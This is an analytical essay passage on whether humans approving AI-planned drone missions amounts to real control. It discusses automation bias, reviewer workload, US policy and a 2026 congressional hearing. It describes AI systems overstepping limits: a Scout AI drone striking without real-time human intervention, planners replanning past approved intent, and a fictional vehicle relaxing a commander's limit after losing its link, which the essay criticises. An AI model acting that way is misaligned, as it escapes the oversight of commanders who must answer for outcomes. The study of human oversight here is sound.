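An operator who chooses from a list may also approve more than they realise. If a drone assigned to a valley runs low on battery and the operator picks "transfer to second drone", the second drone has to drop or postpone some of its own work. The list should show both the transfer and the work that would be dropped or postponed.

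Scout AI, a California start-up, demonstrated a strike with its Fury Orchestrator software. In a press release of 18 February, the company claims that its film of the demonstration shows the software turning a commander's objective into coordinated actions by real ground and air vehicles "without scripted control, CGI, or manual operating" (Scout AI, 2026).

Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, gives more detail, partly from the company's interview with Wired. Somebody entered a command, and a large AI model planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove into position and released the drones, which headed for an empty truck. One drone blew up the truck "without real-time human intervention".

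The company also says that its software "keeps the human at the center", according to NextGen Defense. These two descriptions are compatible if the human decided only at the start. NextGen Defense reports that the system confirmed the order before sending out the vehicles, so it may have read the order back first. A typical order for such a mission was to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield. The commander therefore described the target, but the software judged which object fitted the description and when to attack it.

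In the Canadian table, that puts the payload operator's work at level 7 or above. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* notes that US policy on autonomous weapons calls for human judgement, which is not quite the same as a human in command of each drone. A commander could exercise that judgement before launch, but would then be judging a scene the drones had not yet reached.

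In Lockheed Martin's test, a person had a say over a fuel problem, while in Scout AI's, no person is reported to have confirmed the target before the explosion. The stakes were higher in Scout AI's test, so the case for human approval was stronger there. The target was an empty truck, so the test couldn't show what the system would do if somebody walked up to the truck after the order. Scout AI's chief technology officer told Wired that the software is designed to follow rules of engagement, and the company expected to need at least another year before the software was ready for use. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz thinks the US needs to adopt military AI, but he warned that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

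### Replanning after approval

Both demonstrations involved a single decision followed by a fairly short sequence of actions. In a longer mission, the drones' actions may be quite different from what a person approved.

Suppose the commander approves the plan to search the valley's eight strips of firm ground, starting with the western strips. The staff officer likes this order because a friendly patrol will enter the western side at minute 20, and drones overhead could reveal its position. After launch, a headwind slows one drone, and the planner reorders the passes, as the mission specification allows. At minute 22 a drone flies low over the patrol. No check has failed, because the drone has stayed inside the area, avoided the village and kept to the deadline. But the new plan no longer finishes the western strips before the patrol arrives, which is what made the old plan acceptable.

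The strictest remedy is to cancel the approval whenever the plan changes. Heffner and Hassaine come close to this. They count any change to a mission's route, timing or objectives during the flight as re-tasking, and they want a human to approve it. In the valley, approving 30 small corrections at 20 seconds each would take someone ten minutes, and people who have to approve every correction may soon stop reading them.

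Approving limits would work better than approving a particular route. The commander could approve any plan that searches the eight strips by minute 32, avoids the village and finishes the western side before minute 20. The planner may then change anything else without new approval. If it can no longer meet one of the limits, the approval lapses and the software refers the plan back to a person. This requires the staff officer to write down the reason for liking the plan, and people will sometimes forget. The software could help by showing the vehicle operator how the current plan differs from the approved one, even when it breaks no limit.

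### Many small approvals

Requiring approval for each change doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the changes add up. Suppose the commander accepted a search of eight of the valley's 13 strips, or 62 per cent. The planner suggests dropping one strip because of a headwind, later another so that a drone can circle a suspicious vehicle, and then a third because of a weak battery. Each time, the vehicle operator sees "one strip fewer" and reasonably agrees. The drones now search five strips, or 38 per cent, and nobody has approved a plan that leaves out most of the valley.

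This happens because each request shows only how the new plan differs from the previous one. Every request should also show the total change since the commander's approval. The commander could limit that total in advance, for example by letting the vehicle operator drop at most one strip.

The combined effect of several approvals is harder to see when different people give them. Suppose the recognition software marks a long shape beside a barn. The analyst clicks "possible launcher" to get a second picture. The staff officer approves putting the mark on the shared map so that other crews will look out for the vehicle. The word "possible" is lost before the report reaches the artillery. The artillery officer sees a launcher reported by an analyst and approved by a staff officer, and authorises fire.

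Each of these people gave a sensible answer to the question on the screen at their checkpoint. The analyst asked for another picture, and the staff officer shared a warning. Neither judged that the shape was a launcher, but the artillery officer took their clicks as two confirmations. Before anybody fires, the screen should show the original picture, when the drone took it, and exactly what each person approved. It should also show that the second picture never arrived.

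## Do people catch errors in automatic plans?

The national security law site Just Security notes that many approaches to governing military AI assume human control will act as a safeguard. For a flight plan, that works only if the reviewer notices when the plan is wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers do. In the most useful experiment, from the 1990s, some airline pilots chose a poor route suggested by software even after looking at a better one.

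### Automation bias and other reasons for missing an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the two forms it usually takes. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad guidance. For example, a staff officer approves a route over the village because the planner proposed it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. For example, an analyst passes over a launcher that the recognition software didn't mark.

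People also miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. Suppose the staff officer approves a plan whose restricted zone surrounds the wrong village named Novo Selo. If the planner was right on 500 earlier missions and the screen doesn't show the intended village, the officer may have had good reason to trust the plan and been unlucky. If the officer had a dozen other requests open, the cause may be overload, and if the request expired after ten seconds, it may be lack of time. The error is due to automation bias if the officer could see the unprotected village on the map, had time to look, and accepted the plan anyway.

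The cause of a missed error matters because overload and bias need different remedies. An extra officer relieves overload but may be just as biased as the first. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload and decision biases as separate problems in supervising automated systems. In practice the two overlap, since time pressure makes automation bias more likely, according to earlier research summarised in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

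More accurate software doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A staff officer who has never seen the planner fail has little reason to check its plans for errors.

People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

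### What an approver needs to see

A bad plan can look good on a map. Suppose the planner plans a search of the valley's eight strips of firm ground with the two borrowed drones. In the plan, they reach the valley at minute 11, search for 20 minutes and send the last images at minute 31, one minute before the limit. But the planner calculated these times for calm air. If a wind of 8 metres a second blows along the valley, a pass into the wind takes 8 minutes 20 seconds and a pass with it just over three and a half minutes. The search then takes almost 24 minutes, and the last images arrive at about minute 35, roughly three minutes late.

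The commander could not find this fault by studying the route on the map, because the lines would be the same in any wind. The screen has to show that the plan assumes calm air, and preferably also that a wind above 4 metres a second would make the images late.

The approver also needs to know which plans the planner rejected and why. It may have rejected a search of all 13 strips because the images would be late. A commander whose brigade doesn't cross the river until evening might well prefer that search, but can't choose it without knowing it exists. The screen should also show the skipped strips and any ground the camera can't see, because an approver who sees only the route can check little more than whether it looks sensible.

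### Thirty airline pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how software suggestions affect people's choice of route. They recruited 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to reroute simulated flights around storms, using one of three versions of the same planning software:

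- In the first version, pilots drew their own routes, and the software calculated fuel, arrival times and the best heights.
- The second version could also find a route on request, within limits on turbulence and rain that the pilot set.
- The third version added a suggestion that appeared automatically at the start of each problem.

Ten pilots used each version, and all of them worked through the same four problems. In the third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software treated the weather forecast as certain. It therefore suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged, even though a western route was safer.

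| Number of pilots, out of ten | Drew routes only | Could request a suggestion | Got a suggestion automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: flew the software's reasonable route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Problem 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 3: flew the software's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Problem 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In the best-remembered result, four of ten pilots took the poor route when the software suggested it automatically, compared with one of ten who drew their own routes. With groups this small, the gap could easily be chance. If the software version made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 30 per cent of the time. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this comparison. The evidence for differences on the first problem is much stronger.

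The last row of the table is more surprising. Nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion on the third problem worked out an alternative, so they were not simply clicking "accept". Several plotted the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third. They then chose the software's route without considering whether the storms beside it might grow. One told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

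Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. By their account, pilots who drew a route in the first problem had to choose it leg by leg, so they zoomed in on the point where one leg passed close to the storm. They then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most of the pilots who did not draw a route looked at the finished one on a national map, where it seemed fine. The researchers had not predicted this effect, and admit that they, like those pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

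Lack of time doesn't explain the errors. About half of the three-hour session was training, which left more than 20 minutes for each problem, whereas the commander in the valley has about one minute.

The experiment is old and involved storms over Texas rather than a military search. But its software had the same central fault as in the valley's wind example, which was treating a forecast as fact. The newer planners based on language models add little evidence about human review, since UAV-SwarmAgent's tests had no human participants and "Say the Mission" kept people out of the mission altogether.

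### Identifying aircraft with an algorithm's help

More recent experiments have tested many more people on a simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to identify aircraft with help from a decision aid described as either a human or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

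If the same pattern holds for staff officers, a short introduction to a planner could replace their caution with unearned confidence and make them worse at checking its plans. The survey cannot show whether this happens, because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through training.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

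This result is encouraging, and it counts against the idea that military people defer to machines by habit. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the public had answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets also filled in a survey for a small course bonus, taking a median of 12 minutes, in conditions very different from those in a command post at night.

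Whether people form their own answer before seeing the software's matters even more for flight plans. The participants answered before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two. A commander approving a plan usually sees the software's answer first. Judging one target is also easier than noticing that a plan has left something out, so a low rate of bias in this task may not carry over to the valley flight plan.

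### How many drones one person can check

The number of drones one person can supervise depends on how often each drone needs a decision and how long each decision takes. If each drone sends one request every five minutes and a careful check takes 40 seconds, seven drones would fill 280 of every 300 seconds, or 93 per cent of the operator's time, so seven seems just about possible.

But requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they come at random and keep coming while others wait, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

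```
average wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))
```

Here *s* is the time for one check and *u* is the share of the operator's time that the checks fill. With seven drones, the average wait is 280 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 5.6 km, almost a whole pass of the valley. With four drones, the wait is 23 seconds.

The operator can also shorten the queue by checking less carefully. If each check takes 20 seconds instead of 40, the wait with seven drones falls to about nine seconds. Everything on the screen then looks better, but nothing records the errors that the operator no longer catches. A claim that one person can supervise seven drones, or a hundred, therefore means little without the share of bad plans that the person caught.

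Frequent replanning makes the problem worse. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, which reports an MIT experiment with three rates of replanning, starts from the premise that automation is brittle, so people have to work closely with it, but that doing so could overload them. If the valley planner proposed a new route for each drone every two minutes, the same operator could carefully check the routes of three drones at most, with no time for anything else.

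### The September 2026 hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm, and said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that this speed makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Their warnings are plausible, but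 Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports no measurements from either of them of how often reviewers miss errors.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, has pointed out that systems based on statistical inference can produce very different outputs after a small change in their inputs. A staff officer who has checked 20 good plans for similar valleys may therefore have less reason to trust the next one than it seems.

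Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He wanted reviews after each operation to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. Such reviews would supply the missing evidence, but the Pentagon has become less able to collect it. In May, its inspector general found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for the programme's data platform had ended.

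The hearing took place amid concern about a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials, and American military investigators have said that US forces probably carried it out. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped to select the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing. The strike is therefore not evidence for or against automation bias. Even the Pentagon may not always know whether AI was involved in a strike. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion article, reports that the Pentagon could not determine this for strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly killed civilians.

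The armed forces mainly reply that people still decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). His statement and the Pentagon's policy on human judgement do not contradict the witnesses, who accepted that a person gives the final approval but questioned whether that person can spot a mistake. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what Congress should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

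The commission had opened with a story about a person who did catch an error. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, two young men in a car were firing a machine gun. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could check the report of gunfire against what he saw in the man's face, but an approver whose only information comes from the planner's own screen has no second source to check the plan against.

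### Remedies for poor review

Most of the obvious remedies are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they work. Layton and colleagues suggested showing the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot has to compare them. For the valley search, the software could show the commander the eight-strip search beside the full one. Layton and colleagues did not test their suggestion, and they warned that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one that the software never found.

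They also proposed making uncertainty visible by warning the pilot when a route runs close to a growing storm, or by withholding such a route. This too remained a proposal. A warning would have to be specific, because just adding data can backfire. Some pilots in the experiment looked at the forecast when they needed the current weather, and three of those who drew their own routes on the second problem never opened the wind display.

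Having people do part of the planning before they see the software's answer has somewhat better support, since the pilots who drew their own routes were the ones who thought about the forecast. Instead of drawing 13 passes, a staff officer could mark the two or three places where a launcher is most likely to hide, which would take half a minute. The software could then show whether and when its plan searches them. But one pilot who drew his own route still chose the dangerous gap between the storms, without any suggestion, because he picked each leg separately and never compared whole routes.

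Delaying approval, for example by keeping the button grey for 30 seconds, only addresses errors caused by haste. The pilots had plenty of time and still made mistakes, so a delay would probably help most if the screen displayed a question during the wait, such as "Which strips does this plan skip?" The delay also uses up some of the time before the deadline.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers rely on the same screen. If each catches 60 per cent of bad plans and their misses are independent, only 16 bad plans in 100 get past both. If 25 of the 100 contain a fault that the screen doesn't show, like the assumption about the wind, each reviewer can still catch 60, but both miss those 25 and another three by chance, so 28 get through. The second reviewer should therefore have different information, such as the troops' own report or a separate weather forecast.

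Sharing a job can also make each person less careful. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that drone crews performed better when each member was assigned particular drones than when they shared them, possibly because sharing made it less clear who was responsible. Reviewing plans may differ from controlling drones, but the finding is a reason to give the two reviewers separate questions. One could check the village and the airspace, and the other the coverage and timing.

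Planted errors can both measure and improve review. The software occasionally presents a plan with a known fault, records whether the reviewer objects, and blocks the plan from launch either way. Reviewers then encounter errors more often than once in 500 missions, which may keep them looking. In the valley, planted errors would waste scarce minutes, so they are better used in exercises. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

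### Comparing automatic plans with manual ones

A reviewer may miss 40 per cent of the software's errors, but people who plan by hand make errors too. On the pilots' second problem, four of the ten who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Nearly everyone with access to suggestions took the faster northern route. On the third problem, one pilot without suggestions flew around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible route required.

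Errors in war can be far worse, and large staffs and rigorous procedures don't always prevent them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software doesn't get tired, and it can spot patterns that people miss. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes between images. Speed also protects soldiers. In *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, Gatopoulos and Arhirova quote Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian AI official, as saying that his country had to be "faster than the enemy in decision-making".

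A fair test would therefore compare whole processes. One group of staff officers would plan searches by hand and have colleagues check the plans as usual. A second group would review the software's plans, and a third would mark likely hiding places before seeing the software's plan. All three would get the same orders and deadlines, and some officers would work at the end of a long shift. Mysyshyn asked for tests under realistic time pressure that also show whether operators can interrupt the system, so some faults should appear only after launch.

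The main measure would be the share of orders that result in a seriously flawed plan reaching a drone. Suppose the software produces a seriously flawed plan for 5 per cent of orders and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those plans. Then 2 per cent of orders end in a flawed launch. If officers planning by hand make a serious error in 8 per cent of orders and their colleagues catch half, the figure is 4 per cent. The automatic process would then lead to half as many flawed launches, even though its reviewers miss 40 per cent of the flawed plans.

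The test should also count good plans that reviewers wrongly reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. It should record how much ground the drones observe before the deadline and how serious each remaining error is, because one flight over the village may matter more than three late reports. An average will also hide the difference if the software repeats the same fault in every valley while people make scattered mistakes.

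Such a test would need more than 1,100 orders per group to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 2 per cent failure rate from a 4 per cent one. With far fewer orders, the researchers could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting faults in some of the software's plans. But that could not show how often the software or the officers make mistakes of their own, so the researchers would still need a long run of ordinary orders.

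## Does approving a plan amount to control?

Suppose tests showed that reviewers catch nearly all of a planner's errors. An army might then claim that it controls its drones, because a person approves every plan. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person approved the plan.
2. The drones did only what the plan contained.
3. The person understood the plan.
4. The person could have refused it.
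5. So the person controlled the outcome.

All four premises may be true of the valley search, but the log could show an approval and an uneventful flight even if any one of them were false.

### Testing the argument

After a headwind, the planner may reorder the passes and send the drones on a route that nobody has seen. The army can argue that the commander approved this route by approving a set of limits that it stays within, but this fails if a veto window simply ran out, because then nobody approved anything. Approving limits also covers far more plans than anyone could look at. If eight strips are split evenly between two drones and can be flown in any order and in either direction, there are 8! × 2⁸ possible plans, or about 10.3 million. A person can approve limits without seeing every plan, just as they can approve a speed limit without picturing every journey, but the limits must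 include everything the commander cares about, such as the time when the friendly patrol arrives.

Approving a plan amounts to control if the possible results are few and mild enough for the commander to accept in advance. Drones usually do only what the plan contains, but the results also depend on the ground, the weather and the software on board. If the plan tells a drone to circle anything that looks like a launcher, the drone is still following the plan when it circles a farmer's lorry. A defender of plan approval can point out that a commander cannot foresee every step of a foot patrol either, and nobody concludes that the patrol is out of control.

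US policy on weapons uses a similar test. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. This defence works well for the valley search, where a surprise usually wastes a minute of flying, but it is much weaker when a surprise can kill somebody.

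Whether the commander understands the plan is harder to establish. In the airline experiment from the 1990s, pilots studied a route and still overlooked its dependence on an uncertain forecast. But nobody understands a plan completely, and commanders don't check the arithmetic of a human staff. It should be enough for the commander to know what the plan assumes, what it leaves out and when it would fail. An army could test this before launch by asking the commander what the second drone will do if the first crashes at minute 20.

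Directive 3000.09 requires weapon controls that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Those personnel may be engineers at a test range. An organisation can therefore have all the necessary expertise while the person approving the plan understands very little, but the argument that approval amounts to control depends on that person's understanding.

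The power to refuse a plan also depends on having an alternative. With five minutes left before launch, a commander who refuses the only plan on the screen gets no search, and the brigade crosses the river without knowing about the launchers. Commanders always choose under constraints, and they can keep control if they still have options. A pilot who has to land in a field, for example, controls the landing and can usually pick the field. Refusal would be more realistic if the staff kept a fallback ready, such as the eight passes drawn by hand.

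Suppose the "refuse" button is broken, so the software will launch the drones whatever the officer presses. The officer doesn't know this, studies the plan and presses "approve". In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for a choice even if they had no alternative. On this view, the officer is responsible for approving the plan, despite having no control over whether the drones flew. Identifying a responsible person therefore doesn't show that anyone was in control.

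Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. A person who can only accept or refuse a plan decides whether it goes ahead, but the planning software determines what is in it. If the software compared thousands of plans and displayed one, most of the selection happened before the person saw anything.

The planner used the commander's own criteria for the deadline and the village. But the commander did not supply the default weight for coverage, the assumed chance of detecting a truck under trees, or the map service's guess about which Novo Selo the order meant. People can control these things, but mostly before the approval, when they write the specification and decide who may change it. The premises support the more modest conclusion that the person who approved the plan allowed it to go ahead and must answer for that.

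### Four standards for human involvement

The central rule of Directive 3000.09 says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the word "control". The rule requires makers to design weapons that allow for human judgement, and separate provisions on training and care are meant to ensure that people exercise it.

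The directive has never defined "appropriate". The Arms Control Association criticised the 2023 version for again leaving the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities from 2012. The vagueness has a purpose, though, because one fixed amount of judgement would suit neither a ship's crew who may have seconds to stop an incoming missile nor an officer who may have hours to choose a building to bomb. The flexibility would be easier to defend if the directive gave examples of too little judgement.

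The rule also binds only the Defense Department, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out. It does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border forces.

*Meaningful human control* is the best-known alternative, but it has no agreed definition either. Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier papers. Operators need training and clear information. They need a way to intervene, with enough time to use it. Engineers must have tested the system thoroughly enough to make it predictable and reliable. And a framework of accountability must cover the system from design to scrapping. Approving a flight plan satisfies none of these by itself, though it could be one means of intervening.

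At the United Nations, states negotiate over such weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase looks like a compromise because it keeps "control" and adds "judgement", which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. But "context-appropriate" leaves open the same question as "appropriate", and the phrase is negotiating language that does not bind any state by itself.

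Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with *meaningful human command*. The commander states the intent and the limits, and the machine acts on its own within them, much as a junior officer would. People remain accountable through the chain of command, and no single person has to watch each machine and be able to override it.

These standards diverge most when a radio link fails. Suppose a munition is searching for a target and loses contact with its operator:

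| Standard | Is it acceptable for the munition to continue? |
|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, if it passed its reviews and stays within the intended time and area |
| Meaningful human control, read strictly | No, because nobody can intervene |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | It depends on the context, which the phrase does not specify |
| Meaningful human command | Yes, within the limits the commander delegated |

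### The wounded soldier and the 7 per cent detour

Hepworth and colleagues explain their standard with a fictional rescue. Enemy air defences keep evacuation aircraft from reaching a badly wounded soldier, so the commander puts the soldier in an autonomous ground vehicle bound for a field hospital. The vehicle offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered route and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

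The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails because of a radio dead zone, and takes the detour immediately. The commander learns of this partway through and replies that the detour is approved. The soldier reaches the hospital.

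Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, which good subordinates show when their orders no longer fit the circumstances. Most people would probably want the vehicle to do what it did. But it matters for the argument from approval that the approval came after the decision. By then the commander could only have sent the vehicle back the way it came, which would have taken more time.

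The vehicle also loosened a limit by itself because the link had failed. If that became a general rule, an enemy could give a machine more freedom by jamming its link. It is unclear from the story whether the 7 per cent includes the earlier slowdown. If it doesn't, the total delay is between 9 and 10 per cent, almost twice what the commander allowed.

The commander could remove the difficulty by writing the order to allow 5 per cent while the link works and 10 per cent if it fails. The vehicle would then have had permission for the detour, and the commander would have thought about the trade-off in advance. The story is therefore a better argument for writing orders that cover radio failure than for letting machines relax them.

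The general case against requiring human control rests on three arguments. Constant supervision needs a constant communications link, which an enemy can attack. Waiting for a person loses the speed that armies buy these machines for. Armed forces also already assign responsibility through command, so a standard based on one operator's ability to intervene fits them badly.

The argument about communication links is the strongest, because an operator cannot override a machine that cannot receive commands. But it counts mainly against a strict reading of control, since the four common elements do not require a constant link, and a person can exercise some control in advance by limiting where and for how long a machine operates. As for speed, a reconnaissance drone loses little by waiting 30 seconds for an answer, and a delay is often most worth accepting before an attack.

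The comparison with a junior officer has a more serious weakness. Commanders give lieutenants freedom partly because a lieutenant can question an order, refuse an unlawful one and face a court martial, and a machine cannot do any of these in the relevant sense. Hepworth and colleagues agree that responsibility stays with people and that mutual trust does not carry over to machines. But that means a commander of machines has to answer for more than a commander of lieutenants, while often knowing less about how the subordinate will behave.

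Their evidence is also thin. In 2020, Robert Bunker answered "Yes and No" to whether machines could meet each of four principles of mission command: shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "Yes", relying on their invented rescue scenario, a literature review and recent advances in AI. Elsewhere they acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's side of shared understanding.

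### What Washington changed in 2026

Directive 3000.09 is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public one.

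The memorandum seems closer to the idea of command than to control. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. A system can stay within what a general authorised, and so respect the chain of command, without anybody examining a particular attack. The memorandum also revoked some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. And it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, Mondaq reports, so a company's own limits may not last.

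In April the US military approved a revision of its doctrine on choosing targets that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It describes humans as initiating actions at present, and says that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The argument that approval amounts to control assumes that a person approves an action before it begins, and that assumption fails if AI initiates the action and a person only monitors it.

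A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, while the doctrine's passage comes from a chapter on the future, so the two statements are compatible. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

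### One order form, three systems

Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

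A great deal therefore depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks does, but a type of tank does not. This is how the 2023 text would apply to three versions of the valley mission:

| System | Who or what selects the target | Status under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A planner sends unarmed drones to search the valley | Nobody, since there is no attack | Outside it, because it excludes unarmed platforms |
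| The same planner passes its finds to a separate artillery crew | The officer in charge of the artillery | The planner and drones are outside it. A guided shell could be semi-autonomous |
| A munition searches the valley for any truck-mounted rocket launcher and attacks it | The munition | Autonomous weapon, needing senior approval before formal development and again before use |

The strike-crew version is harder to classify. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to use software that finds, identifies and ranks possible targets, as long as an operator decides which of them to attack. If the Pentagon treated the planner, the drones and the guns as one weapon system, that system would be semi-autonomous. If it treats them as separate, the directive doesn't cover the drones, because they are unarmed, or ordinary shells, because they are unguided. The software could then choose where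 to look, recognise a vehicle and pass its coordinates to the guns, and the directive's rules on testing, screens and human judgement would not apply to any part of the chain. The laws of war and the military's own targeting procedures still would.

The searching munition is easier to classify because "truck-mounted rocket launcher" is only a type of target, so the munition itself selects the specific launcher to attack. The directive exempts certain defensive weapons from senior review, such as those that protect a manned base from incoming missiles, but the exemption does not cover a munition that searches a valley for targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

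The same munition can be classified differently depending on the circumstances. If an operator has just seen three launchers in a wood and sends the munition after those three, it is attacking a specific group and may count as semi-autonomous. Its users must have good reason to expect that it will find only those three when its sensor switches on. Scout AI's order to destroy a blue truck falls in between, because it described a single object but left the software to find it.

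US policy treats approving a plan of attack and choosing what to attack as different acts. Even if a commander has approved the munition's search area, its deadline and the kind of vehicle it looks for, the directive does not treat the commander as having selected the target.

The staff officer's form barely reflects any of this. The area of interest, target type, deadline, priority and village zone could be identical for all three systems. The valley's mission specification has no field for what a drone should do when it finds something, because everyone assumed it would send a picture. If the battalion later bought searching munitions that accepted the same format, the old specification would still be complete and valid, and the munition's default setting would determine what it did when it found something.

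Some entries would also have the wrong values. A 300-metre margin around the village may be ample for a camera drone but too small for an explosive. A recognition program good enough to suggest pictures to an analyst may be useless for attacking. In the earlier example, about four alerts in 43 were real, so a munition that attacked on its first alert would hit the wrong thing about nine times in ten.

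The specification should therefore have a compulsory field for what the vehicle does when it finds a target, with "report only" as the default. Planning software should refuse to send a reconnaissance specification to an armed vehicle. An officer who wants an attack should have to start a new order and justify each margin again.

### Distinction and precaution

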